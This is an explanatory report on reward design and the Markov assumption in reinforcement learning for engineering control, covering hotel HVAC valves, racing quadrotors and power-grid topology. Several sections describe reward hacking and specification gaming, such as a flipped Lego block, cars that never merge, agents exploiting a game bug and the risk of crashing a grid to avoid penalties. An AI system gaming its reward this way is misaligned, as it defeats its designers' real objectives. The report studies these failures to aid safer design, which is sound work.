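# Reward Design and the Markov Assumption in Reinforcement Learning for Physical Engineering Systems

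## What does a learned controller optimise, and what is it assumed to know?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a controller improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. Games suited the method early on. In their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore wrote that a backgammon program trained by playing against itself was among the best few players in the world. In backgammon, the rules supply the score, and the board shows everything that matters for the next move.

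Engineers now apply reinforcement learning to buildings, robots, vehicles, power systems and fusion devices. In these systems someone has to write the score, or reward, and it often represents what the engineers want poorly. The mathematics of learning also assumes the Markov property, which means that the controller's inputs contain everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next. Sensors, delays and wear often break this assumption. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists poorly specified rewards, partial observation and delay separately among nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems.

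### One valve, three kinds of controller

Chilled water flowing through a coil cools the air in a hotel room, and a valve sets the flow. The valve, coil, room and walls make up the plant, the physical system under control. Every five minutes, a controller reads sensors and chooses an action, which is a valve position between 0% (closed) and 100% (open). *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman et al., 2026) describes a learned controller that does this. Since September 2026, it has run on 104 units in a hotel in shadow mode, which means the software logs the valve positions it computes from live data but does not execute them. Its effect on comfort and energy in a real building is therefore still unknown.

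The usual controller for such a valve is a fixed feedback rule, the proportional-integral (PI) law:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Here $e$ is the room temperature minus its target and $u$ is the valve command. The first term opens the valve in proportion to the error, and the integral keeps opening it as long as an error remains. A technician sets the constants $K_p$ and $K_i$ at commissioning, and the rule does not change afterwards.

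Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the room instead. At every step, it uses new measurements to search for the best sequence of valve positions over a short horizon, then applies only the first position. MPC can perform very well, but Ruelens, Iacovella and colleagues (2015) point out in *Learning Agent for a Heat-Pump Thermostat With a Set-Back Strategy* that its performance is limited by the accuracy of its model.

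A learned controller replaces both the fixed formula and the search with a policy, written $\pi$, which is a function (usually a neural network) from inputs to actions. The hotel policy takes 21 inputs, including temperatures, humidity, energy use, recent actions, the target and the weather. Training sets the network's weights, and the running controller only has to evaluate the network. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the practical advantage is that nobody has to build and maintain a validated physics model for each building. This often saves less work than it seems to, because engineers usually train the policy in a simulator before using it in an occupied building, and somebody has to build that simulator.

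### Reward, return and discount

The reward at the hotel combines four terms, in slightly simplified form:

$$r_{t+1} = w_c\,C + w_e\,E - c_s\,\frac{|a_t - a_{t-1}|}{\Delta_{\max}} - w_v\,\frac{a_t}{100}$$

The comfort term $C$ is 0 while the temperature stays within half a degree of target and falls to −1 at two degrees off. The energy term $E$ turns negative once consumption passes a set level. The last two terms penalise moving the valve and holding it open. For air-handling units, Ali and colleagues weight comfort at 0.4 and energy at 0.6, and in choosing that ratio they decide how much discomfort a saved kilowatt-hour is worth. Engineers can impose a limit they refuse to trade off, such as a ceiling on carbon dioxide, as a constraint outside the reward.

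Training does not maximise each reward separately. It maximises the expected return, the discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\,r_{t+2} + \gamma^2\,r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, is a design choice that makes later rewards count for less. The hotel controller uses $\gamma = 0.98$ per five-minute step, so a reward an hour away keeps 78% of its weight, one twelve hours away about 5%, and one a day away 0.3%. Cooling the building at night to prepare for the next afternoon's heat would therefore add almost nothing to the policy's discounted return, even if it were sensible. Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example in which the rewards stay the same but the best first action differs depending on whether the objective is total reward over five steps, reward discounted at 0.9 per step, or long-run average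 reward.

The true objective is what the engineers and guests want, whether or not it is written down. The formula above is a proxy reward for that objective. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) write in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* that the learner maximises the reward "exactly as written".

### The Markov decision process

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, a reward function $R$, and the discount factor $\gamma$. The process owes its name to one condition:

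$$\Pr(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, H_t) = \Pr(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $H_t$ is the history before step $t$, meaning every earlier state and action. Under the Markov assumption, once the present state and action are known, this history doesn't help predict the next state or the next reward. People often leave the reward out of this definition, and the omission matters later in this report.

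The Markov condition restricts the description of the plant more than the plant itself, so the designer has to choose a state that satisfies it. The state of a moving mass, for example, must include velocity as well as position. Control engineers make the same kind of choice when they select the variables of a state-space model, as *The Crucial Role of Problem Formulation in Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, Krau and colleagues, 2025) points out.

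Most learning algorithms lean on the Markov property through their value estimates. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. For the best possible policy these action values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s_{t+1},a') \,\middle|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

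Q-learning turns the equation into an update. After each step it nudges the stored estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the state that followed:

$$y = r_{t+1} + \gamma\max_{b}Q(s_{t+1},b), \qquad Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,y$$

Here $y$ is the target of the update, $b$ ranges over the actions available in the new state, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update.

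Suppose the stored value of setting the valve to 40% in some state is −9.0. The controller takes this action, receives a reward of −0.2, and reaches a state where the best stored value is −10. The target for the update is −0.2 + 0.98 × (−10) = −10.0, so with a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1 the stored value moves from −9.0 to −9.1.

The −10 stands in for all the reward after the next step, so learning doesn't have to wait hours for the outcome. This substitution is valid only if the number is right however the plant reached that state. If the past still affects what happens next, a single entry has to cover several different futures. The hotel controller uses an actor-critic design, in which one network is the policy and others estimate returns, but those estimates rely on the same one-step substitution.

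When the Markov property holds, the entries in Q-learning's table converge to $Q^*$ with probability 1, provided the learner keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks $\alpha$ at a suitable rate.

### The heat in the walls

A room thermometer measures the temperature of the air, but the walls, floors and furniture store far more heat than the air does, and no sensor measures their temperature. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) formalises this partial observability by adding to the MDP a set of observations and a probability $O(o \mid s)$ of receiving observation $o$ in state $s$. The plant still has a state with the Markov property, but the controller receives only $o$.

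Ruelens and colleagues simulate a 200 m² house with two temperatures, $T_{in}$ for the air and $T_m$ for the building's mass. Without sun and occupants, their equations reduce to

$$C_a\,\dot T_{in} = H_m(T_m - T_{in}) + U_a(T_{out} - T_{in}) + Q, \qquad C_m\,\dot T_m = H_m(T_{in} - T_m)$$

where $Q$ is the heat that the equipment adds to the air, negative for cooling. Their well-insulated house has $H_m$ = 6863 and $U_a$ = 272 watts per degree, and heat capacities $C_a$ = 2.441 and $C_m$ = 9.896 megajoules per degree. Let it be 30 °C outside and 24 °C in the room, with the valve position fixed so that the coil removes 1.6 kilowatts, just enough to cancel the heat leaking in. If the walls are also at 24 °C, nothing changes. If they are at 25 °C, the equations put the room at 24.5 °C five minutes later. If they are at 23 °C, it ends up at 23.5 °C.

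So the same reading, weather and valve position lead to outcomes one degree apart, and the hotel's reward starts to penalise discomfort at half a degree. This model has only one hidden temperature, but a real building has many.

A Q-learner that receives only the air temperature and the weather uses the same entry for a room at 24 °C whether its walls are warm or cool. The stored value is an average that depends on how often the walls were warm at that temperature during data collection. That frequency depends on the policy in use. For example, a policy that cools hard in the morning makes cool walls common in the afternoon, so the averages learned under it no longer apply when the policy changes. Kaelbling and colleagues conclude that Q-learning on raw observations loses its convergence guarantee. They add that it still works well when violations of the Markov property are small, though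 researchers have built simple environments that make it oscillate.

Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, proves that a basic method for estimating a fixed policy's value still converges without the Markov property, provided that long-run averages settle and the influence of the distant past fades quickly enough. A form of Q-learning that sorts continuous readings into bins also converges. But the limit belongs to an auxiliary Markov process built from the long-run statistics of what the controller receives, so a flat learning curve can mean that the estimates have converged to values for that process rather than for the real plant.

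How much this matters in buildings has to be tested empirically. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues say that the Markov property "holds only approximately" there, and that designers usually add past measurements, calendar features and forecasts to the inputs to get closer to it. In principle, a controller with a good model could do better by computing a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible wall temperatures given everything it has received so far. Belief states have the Markov property, but they are continuous, which makes the resulting problem hard to solve exactly.

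### Four faults that look alike

Suppose the learned valve controller lets the room overheat every afternoon. At least four different faults could produce that behaviour.

- A wrong reward: the best policy under the written reward is one that the engineers do not want. Ali and colleagues give no credit for using less energy than the set level, because with such credit a closed valve earns reward while comfort collapses.
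- A missing state variable: the reward is fine, but the inputs omit something physical that shapes what happens next, such as the heat in the walls. A delay between command and effect has the same result, since commands still on their way are part of the state.
- A reward that depends on history: the inputs may describe the physics completely, yet the same state and action earn different rewards depending on what happened earlier. An electricity bill that charges for the month's highest power draw works like this.
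- A failure to optimise: the reward and the inputs are both sound, and training has not found a good policy. Perhaps it explored too little or stopped too early.

A perfect optimiser, with unlimited data and computing time, would fix only the failure to optimise and none of the other problems on the list. If the reward were wrong, it would find the closed valve sooner. If the wall temperature were missing, it could do no better than the best policy that air readings allow, which may be well short of what the plant permits. If the bill depended on history, no fixed function of state and action would give the reward, so the problem would not be an MDP until somebody added the missing variable to the state.

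A missing state variable breaks the Markov equation through the next state, and a history-dependent reward breaks it through the reward. The missing information is also found in different places. A probe in the wall would measure the stored heat, but no sensor on the plant can show how high last week's peak was, because that is kept in the billing record. The hotel's penalty for moving the valve also depends on history, but this is harmless because it refers to the previous command, and the policy's inputs include recent actions.

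Behaviour alone can mislead even the person who built the system. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching program in which a simulated agent crosses a five-by-five grid towards a goal worth +10, avoiding two pits that normally carry a reward of −10. When Jueng changed the pit reward to +5, the agent ended in a pit in all ten runs, and Jueng at first blamed a badly written reward. An exact calculation showed that the edited reward still favoured the goal, since walking there was worth 6.38 and falling into the pit only about 4.0. The agent seldom reached the goal because the pit was nearer and ended the run. At a pit reward of +20 the agent behaved in the same way, but the pit was then the best destination. The pit becomes the better choice when its reward exceeds 7.774.

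That test needs the exact optimal policy, which can be computed for a grid of 25 cells but not for a hotel. Engineers therefore have to work from indirect evidence, and Schäfer and colleagues complain that too many of them start with the training settings rather than the reward and the state.

The list of four is not complete either. Ali and colleagues trained their first controller in a simulator that predicted each unit's response by looking up similar moments in the building's logs. In one run the reward stayed flat for 600,000 steps because the simulated room was not responding to the valve. A flat reward like this could be mistaken for a training failure. For 26 of 45 units, the simulator also predicted that valve opening and energy use would move in opposite directions, although they rise together in the raw data. Ali and colleagues corrected the energy model, and later dropped the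 simulator and trained on the building's recorded transitions.

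## How does a faulty reward turn into bad control?

If the reward favours the wrong behaviour, a learned controller can fail even when its simulator, inputs and training are sound. The reward may leave out part of the true objective, give the wrong relative weights to the parts it includes, or make the return higher for ending a run early than for completing it. The policy then earns a high return while doing badly on the true objective. Researchers call this reward hacking.

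*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a block-stacking task whose designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The learned policy turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without any stacking.

### A cost the reward leaves out

Suppose a reward scores a drone only on how closely it follows the pilot's commands. Every motor command drains the battery, heats the motors and wears them, but none of this changes the reward. If two policies track equally well, they earn the same return, so training doesn't favour the gentler one. If working the motors harder improves tracking even slightly, the harsher policy earns a higher return, however much damage it does.

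A made-up calculation shows how a small improvement in tracking can bring a larger increase in wear. Let $x$, between 0 and 1, be how hard the policy works the motors. Let the tracking penalty be $(1-x)^2$ and the wear penalty $0.5x$. Training on tracking alone pushes $x$ to 1, but the sum of the two penalties is lowest at $x = 0.75$. Going from 0.75 to 1 removes about 0.06 of tracking penalty and adds 0.125 of wear penalty. A policy that ignores wear increases its effort until more effort no longer improves tracking, so backing off slightly from that point reduces wear with almost no loss of tracking.

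### Jittery motors on a real drone

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem on a racing quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The pilot requests rates of rotation about three axes, and the policy sets the four motor commands. In simulation, they trained a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, on a reward that contained only the tracking error. The policy's motor commands swung rapidly over a wide range. The reward did not account for smoothness, or for the power use, heat and wear that depend on it.

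Mysore and colleagues left that reward alone and added two regularisation terms, which are penalties on the policy network itself:

$$J^{\text{CAPS}} = J - \lambda_T\,\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1})\rVert - \lambda_S\,\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar s_t)\rVert$$

$J$ is the usual training objective, and $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_S$ set the strength of the penalties. The temporal term penalises a change in command from one step to the next. The spatial term penalises the difference between the commands for the current state $s_t$ and a random nearby state $\bar s_t$, which discourages the network from reacting strongly to sensor noise. The method is called Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS). In simulation with the same tracking-only reward, it gave similar tracking and kept peak motor use below 20%.

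A smoothness penalty in the reward influences the network only through estimates of return, which can be poor. Training can instead adjust the network's outputs directly.

The flight tests compared CAPS with Neuroflight, an earlier controller from the same research group. Neuroflight's reward already included a term for smoothness, and its commands were smooth in simulation, but on the drone they oscillated and overheated the motors. The tests also included a PID controller, which is the PI rule plus a term for how fast the error is changing.

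| Controller, in real flight | Mean tracking error (degrees per second) | Mean current (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned PID | 5.01 | 8.07 |
| Neuroflight, best policy | 5.19 | 22.87 |
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 |
| Both terms (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 |

Mysore and colleagues report the fall from 22.87 to 4.86 amps as an almost 80% cut in power consumption. The tracking error rose by almost 80%, from 5.19 to 9.28 degrees per second, which they considered acceptable for flight. The PID controller tracked better than CAPS but drew more current, so choosing between them depends on how much precision the pilot needs. The CAPS figures are averages over ten separately trained policies, all of which could fly.

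This is good evidence that the method works on hardware, but it doesn't isolate the effect of an omitted cost, because the CAPS policies differed from Neuroflight in both reward and regularisation. For real flight, the CAPS policies also needed a reward for minimum thrust to support the drone's weight. Neuroflight's failure suggests that a smoothness term in the reward is not enough if the policy is overfitted to the simulator.

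Some of the jitter was also a training failure. In a one-dimensional test problem, the action moved the plant directly, so the ideal command was the remaining distance to the target. That rule is smooth and tracks perfectly, so a perfect optimiser would have found it without any smoothness penalty. The learners instead behaved like on-off switches, jumping back and forth around the target, apparently because they got stuck in behaviour learned early in training.

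Filtering the commands after training, which an engineer might prefer, can also harm control. Mysore and colleagues tried several filters on the test problem. Some caused small overshoots and one caused a complete loss of control, because the filter changed how the plant responded to the network. Training with the filter in place could also fail completely, probably because the network's inputs didn't include the filter's memory. Adding that history to the inputs helped on simple tasks but not on the drone.

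Smoothness terms of this kind are still in use. In *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control*, Yu and Lee (2025) use a reward that penalises crashes and errors in position, heading and speed, but has no term for the motor commands. They warn that high-frequency commands can overheat motors and cause mechanical failure, so they add temporal, spatial and magnitude penalties during training, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. Their real flights compare network designs, so the results don't show how much the penalties contributed.

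### Weights that favour the wrong trade

Once engineers add a missing cost to the reward, they have to give it a weight, which works as a price. A weighted sum favours giving up an amount $\Delta A$ of one objective to gain $\Delta B$ of another whenever

$$w_B\,\Delta B > w_A\,\Delta A$$

This holds even if the trade abandons the first objective altogether.

The closed valve in the hotel is an example of this trade-off, so Ali and colleagues set the bonus for low energy use to zero.

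Suppose the bonus could reach one unit, a size chosen here only for illustration. With the valve shut in a hot climate, the room drifts more than two degrees from its target and the comfort term falls to its limit of −1. With weights of 0.4 for comfort and 0.6 for energy, and leaving out the small penalties for valve movement and opening, the scores per step are

$$\text{valve shut: } 0.4 \times (-1) + 0.6 \times (+1) = +0.2$$

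$$\text{comfortable room at target energy use: } 0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0$$

The policy would receive the extra 0.2 at every step while the valve stayed shut. Including the two omitted penalties would increase this advantage, because a valve that stays shut incurs neither.

This result depends on the size of the bonus and the weights. The shut valve would score below zero if the bonus were less than two-thirds of a unit, and it would score −0.2 if the two weights were swapped. A comfortable room could also earn a bonus, and it would outscore the shut valve if it saved more than a third of a unit. But Ali and colleagues set the energy target at the fifth percentile of use while the equipment is active, so energy use in normal operation would seldom fall below it.

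The limit on the comfort penalty adds to the problem. The penalty stops growing at two degrees from the target, so a room ten degrees too warm scores the same as one two degrees too warm. In one simulated experiment, the controller spent between 11% and 51% of its steps more than two degrees from the target, where the comfort term did not indicate which way to move the temperature.

Removing the bonus does not completely close the loophole. For air-handling units, the penalty for each unit of energy above the target is 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5, while the penalty for even extreme discomfort is only 0.4. If keeping the room comfortable takes more than about 0.27 units of energy above the target, shutting the valve still earns a higher reward. Whether this happens in practice depends on how the energy readings are scaled. The problem was found in the design, and no guest's room has overheated because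 of it, since the controller has run only in shadow mode.

Neuroflight's reward had weights that were much further apart. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, list its five parts:

- Reducing the tracking error by one unit earns 1.
- A motor command that jumps by its full range costs 100.
- Low motor use earns up to 1,000 per step while the tracking error stays within a set band.
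- Commanding a motor beyond its maximum brings a penalty with a weight of one billion.
- Leaving a motor idle when the pilot wants the drone to rotate brings another penalty with a weight of one billion.

Inside the error band, a policy earns 10 points for lowering average motor use by 1% of its range and loses 10 points for a 10% jump in a motor command. Probably no one chose this trade-off deliberately. Only one of dozens of trained policies was controllable on the real drone, and Mysore and colleagues suspect that the reward was the main reason.

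Their alternative is to scale each part of the reward to between 0 and 1, then multiply the parts instead of adding them. With three parts, and leaving out a small constant that keeps the product above zero, the reward is

$$r = (r_1\,r_2\,r_3)^{1/3}$$

Suppose one policy scores 1, 1 and 0 on the three parts, and another scores 0.6 on each. A plain average gives them 0.67 and 0.6, so the policy that fails completely on one objective ranks higher. The multiplied reward gives them 0 and 0.6. The designer still has to weigh the parts against each other when using multiplication, because the range used to scale each part affects how much it matters.

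In real flight, policies trained this way averaged a tracking error of 4.20 degrees per second and a current of 5.86 amps, better than the PID controller on both measures. Mysore and colleagues had also changed the policy's inputs and the commands it trained on, so the improvement can't be credited to multiplication alone. Trade-offs also remained, as the policies tended to favour yaw (rotation about the vertical axis), sometimes at the expense of roll and pitch. Large yaw commands occasionally jolted the drone.

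The same paper includes a cleaner comparison in simulation, using a two-legged running robot called Half Cheetah. When the reward was the sum of its parts, some policies covered more ground by pushing more joints to their limits and using more energy. Multiplying the parts instead removed the advantage of this trade-off. Policies trained on the multiplied reward scored lower on the original summed reward and higher on the multiplied one.

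### When ending the run early pays

A training episode in a simulator usually ends when the plant fails, for example when a drone crashes or a grid blacks out. The penalties stop at that point. If the net reward at each step is negative, failing early can therefore be the best policy under the written reward.

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the reward is −1 per step. Ignoring discounting, a policy that completes the task has a return of −100. A policy that forces a shutdown at the first step receives −1 for that step and a shutdown penalty of −20, for a return of −21. The shutdown has the higher return, so an optimiser that works correctly will favour it.

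More generally, let each step cost $c$, let the full run last $T$ steps, and let a shutdown after $k$ steps carry a penalty $P$. Shutting down is better when

$$ck + P < cT, \quad\text{or}\quad P < c\,(T-k)$$

In the example, the penalty would have to exceed 99 to make finishing worthwhile. It may have to be larger still at the start of training. If an early policy loses 5 per step, shutting down gives a higher return than finishing for any penalty below 495, so the learner may learn to trigger a shutdown before it learns to control the plant.

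Adding a constant to the reward can reverse the preference. If every step earns 2 more, a full run earns +100 and an immediate shutdown earns 1 − 20 = −19. The constant matters here because the policy controls how long a run lasts. If all runs had the same length, adding a constant at every step would not change which policy is best.

In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) use agents to control a simulated grid with five substations by changing how its lines, generators and loads connect. They warn that mostly negative rewards could teach an agent to crash the grid early to stop accumulating penalties. This risk was one reason for their reward design, but they don't report an agent doing this.

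Their reward is based on the value of the energy lost in the grid. The electricity price cancels out of the formula, which leaves

$$r = \frac{\text{power delivered to loads}}{\text{power generated}}$$

for valid actions, and 0 for invalid ones. Each step therefore earns between 0 and 1. A full run covers a week in 2,016 five-minute steps, and a blackout forfeits everything the agent could still have earned. No separate blackout penalty is needed.

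Other designers of grid controllers also use such penalties, and van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, list values from 0 to −300. The effect of a penalty depends on the rewards for ordinary steps. One reward in their survey is the same ratio of delivered to generated power, minus 0.9, with −1 for a blackout. If the grid loses 4% of its power, each step earns 0.06, so the controller gains by keeping the grid running. If it loses 12%, each step earns −0.02, and 50 such steps lose as much reward as a blackout. Van der Sar and colleagues say that this reward has performed well, so losses that high may have been rare.

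Another way to avoid the problem is to keep counting future penalties when a run is interrupted. Ali and colleagues never mark a hotel run as finished. If the data end or the run reaches a time limit, the learner treats the run as cut short and still accounts for future rewards.

### Checking the agents against a second score

A learner can do well on its own reward and badly on everything else, so Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues also scored their agents with a measure from a grid-control competition, Learning to Run a Power Network. The measure adds up the cost of energy losses. If a blackout occurs, it instead counts the cost of all unserved demand from then on, at more than the normal electricity price. It therefore includes the costs that disappear when a training run ends early.

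An agent that does nothing scores 0. Many of the trained agents scored above 100, including in two scenarios that were not part of their training. It is unclear how much money this saves, because the paper's text equates a score of 100 with an 80% saving over doing nothing, while the caption of the results figure gives 20%.

Doing nothing is also a weak baseline, because it kept the grid running to the end in only 3 of the 20 scenarios. Much of the saving may therefore come from avoiding blackouts. The second score is still a useful check, since an agent that crashed the grid to cut its losses would do very badly on it.

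This measure is less useful for finding other omissions, because it and the training reward both include energy losses. Neither penalizes switching, for example, although the agents in the simulation could reconfigure any number of lines at once. Van der Sar and colleagues describe the cost of such switching as negligible, so this omission may do no harm.

### Does stronger optimisation always hurt?

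A better optimiser may produce worse control if the reward is faulty. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm can find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in the objective, while a weaker one misses the exploit and ends up closer to what the designer intended.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this idea in four simulated environments: road traffic, COVID response, insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. For each environment, they defined a "true" reward to represent the real objective. They trained policies on nine proxy rewards and scored those policies on the true rewards.

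They measured a learner's capability mainly by the size of its neural networks, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The table shows how the true reward changed as the networks grew.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
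| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of them it dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions.

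In one clear example, self-driving cars had to join a motorway from a slip road. The true objective included a short average commute, but the proxy reward was for high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged.

When the proxy reward is average speed, a policy can score higher by keeping a car stopped. In a made-up example, nine cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all ten then travel at 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If it stays put and the other nine travel at 30, the average across all ten is 27, but the tenth car never reaches its destination.

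In the insulin experiment, the reward accounted for the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but not the price of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, which makes one visit as expensive as about 4,200 units of insulin. They found that the larger network's treatment cost more overall.

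Whether this is bad control depends on whose objective counts. Pan and colleagues took the position of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but a patient with good insurance might reasonably prefer the larger network. Similarly, in the COVID result, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It scored badly only because the true reward also included a penalty for the political damage of acting before the public could see a crisis.

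Pan and colleagues also varied capability in ways closer to an engineer's choices. When they let the policy set acceleration more finely in the traffic simulation, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the COVID simulation, more testing gave the policy better information about infections, and the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, longer training first improved both rewards and then lowered the true one. The proxy in that experiment gave too little weight to smooth movement, a fault listed as harmless in the table. So the count of five depends partly on which kind of capability one increases.

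A strong correlation between the proxy and true rewards did not guarantee safety. The two usually rose and fell together across the runs of a given policy, even where training on the proxy did damage. In the merging example, however, they moved in opposite directions. A correlation describes the behaviour a policy already produces, and further training can lead to behaviour outside that range.

Stronger optimisation of a proxy can also raise the true reward. In the other Riverraid experiment, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points. In the reverse of the shutdown problem, a few agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, and they collected the survival reward without playing.

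A better optimiser helps when the remaining ways to raise the proxy reward also serve the true objective. On the quadrotor's one-dimensional test problem, for example, it would have removed the jitter. A better optimiser does harm when the easy gains are gone and the remaining ways to raise the proxy reward worsen something that reward omits.

The sudden drops are a problem because engineers can't predict them from a steady trend. A team could test a small network, see safe behaviour and then get very different behaviour from a larger network trained on the same reward. How often this happens on physical plants is unknown. All of Pan and colleagues' results come from simulation, and some of their networks were tiny. The merging policy they treated as trustworthy had only four hidden units.

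Mysore and colleagues found that quadrotor policies trained for longer did better in simulation but often worse on the real drone, with noisier motor commands. Their data were incomplete, and they call the finding preliminary. In this case, the extra training probably fitted the policies to details of the simulator that the real drone did not share. The researchers stopped training at about one million steps, even though the simulated tracking error was still falling.

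## When do rewards added to speed up learning change the task?

The rewards in the previous section were meant to describe the goal. Engineers also add shaping rewards, which only help the learner find the goal. They are most useful when success is rare.

Suppose a robot arm receives a reward of 1 for fitting a plug into a socket and 0 for everything else, and that fitting the plug takes 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time. A policy that chooses at random succeeds about once in $4^{20}$ attempts, or roughly once in a trillion. Until the first success, every reward is 0, and a Q-learner whose table starts at 0 doesn't change any entry. A small bonus for bringing the plug closer to the socket gives the learner nonzero rewards almost at once. But training maximises the bonus together with the original reward, so the bonus can change which policy is best.

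### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used Sarsa, an algorithm similar to Q-learning, to train a controller to balance a simulated bicycle and steer it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded driving towards the goal but did not penalise driving away from it. The bicycle rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The controller received reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and no penalty on the rest.

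Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move scores −1, entering the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting, so the best policy goes straight to the goal. If every forward move also earns a bonus of 3, a forward move scores +2 and a backward move still scores −1, so going forward and back earns +1. The learner can repeat this any number of times before entering the goal, so delaying the goal always earns more.

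The fix is to subtract as much for a backward move as the bonus adds for a forward move. Klassen assigns the four positions the values 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds the change in value to each move's reward. A forward move still scores +2, but a backward move now scores −4. Together, the two moves score −2, the same as without the bonus.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate, collecting the reward repeatedly. A bonus that the learner can collect only once per run avoids this problem. However, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, notes that even a one-time bonus can change which route the learner prefers.

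### Adding a reward that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this bookkeeping into a theorem. Let the potential $\Phi(s)$ be a bounded function of the state, such as minus the distance to the goal. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the shaping reward is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the same discount factor that the learner uses. Over a run of $N$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

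$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})\big]$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the plant arrives in that state and a minus sign when it leaves. Both copies carry the same discount, so they cancel and leave

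$$\gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the run never ends, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on the starting state, so every policy's expected return from a given start shifts by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and a near-optimal policy remains near-optimal.

The Bellman equation gives the same result. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides and rearranging produces

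$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + F(s,s') + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\right]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with $Q^*-\Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. In any one state, subtracting $\Phi$ changes the value of every action by the same amount, so the best action does not change.

The theorem rules out a policy that raises its total return by looping, but some steps around a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against reading the theorem as a ban on such steps. The theorem's converse is that no other form of added reward is safe on every plant. A different bonus may be harmless on a particular plant, but the designer has to show that it is.

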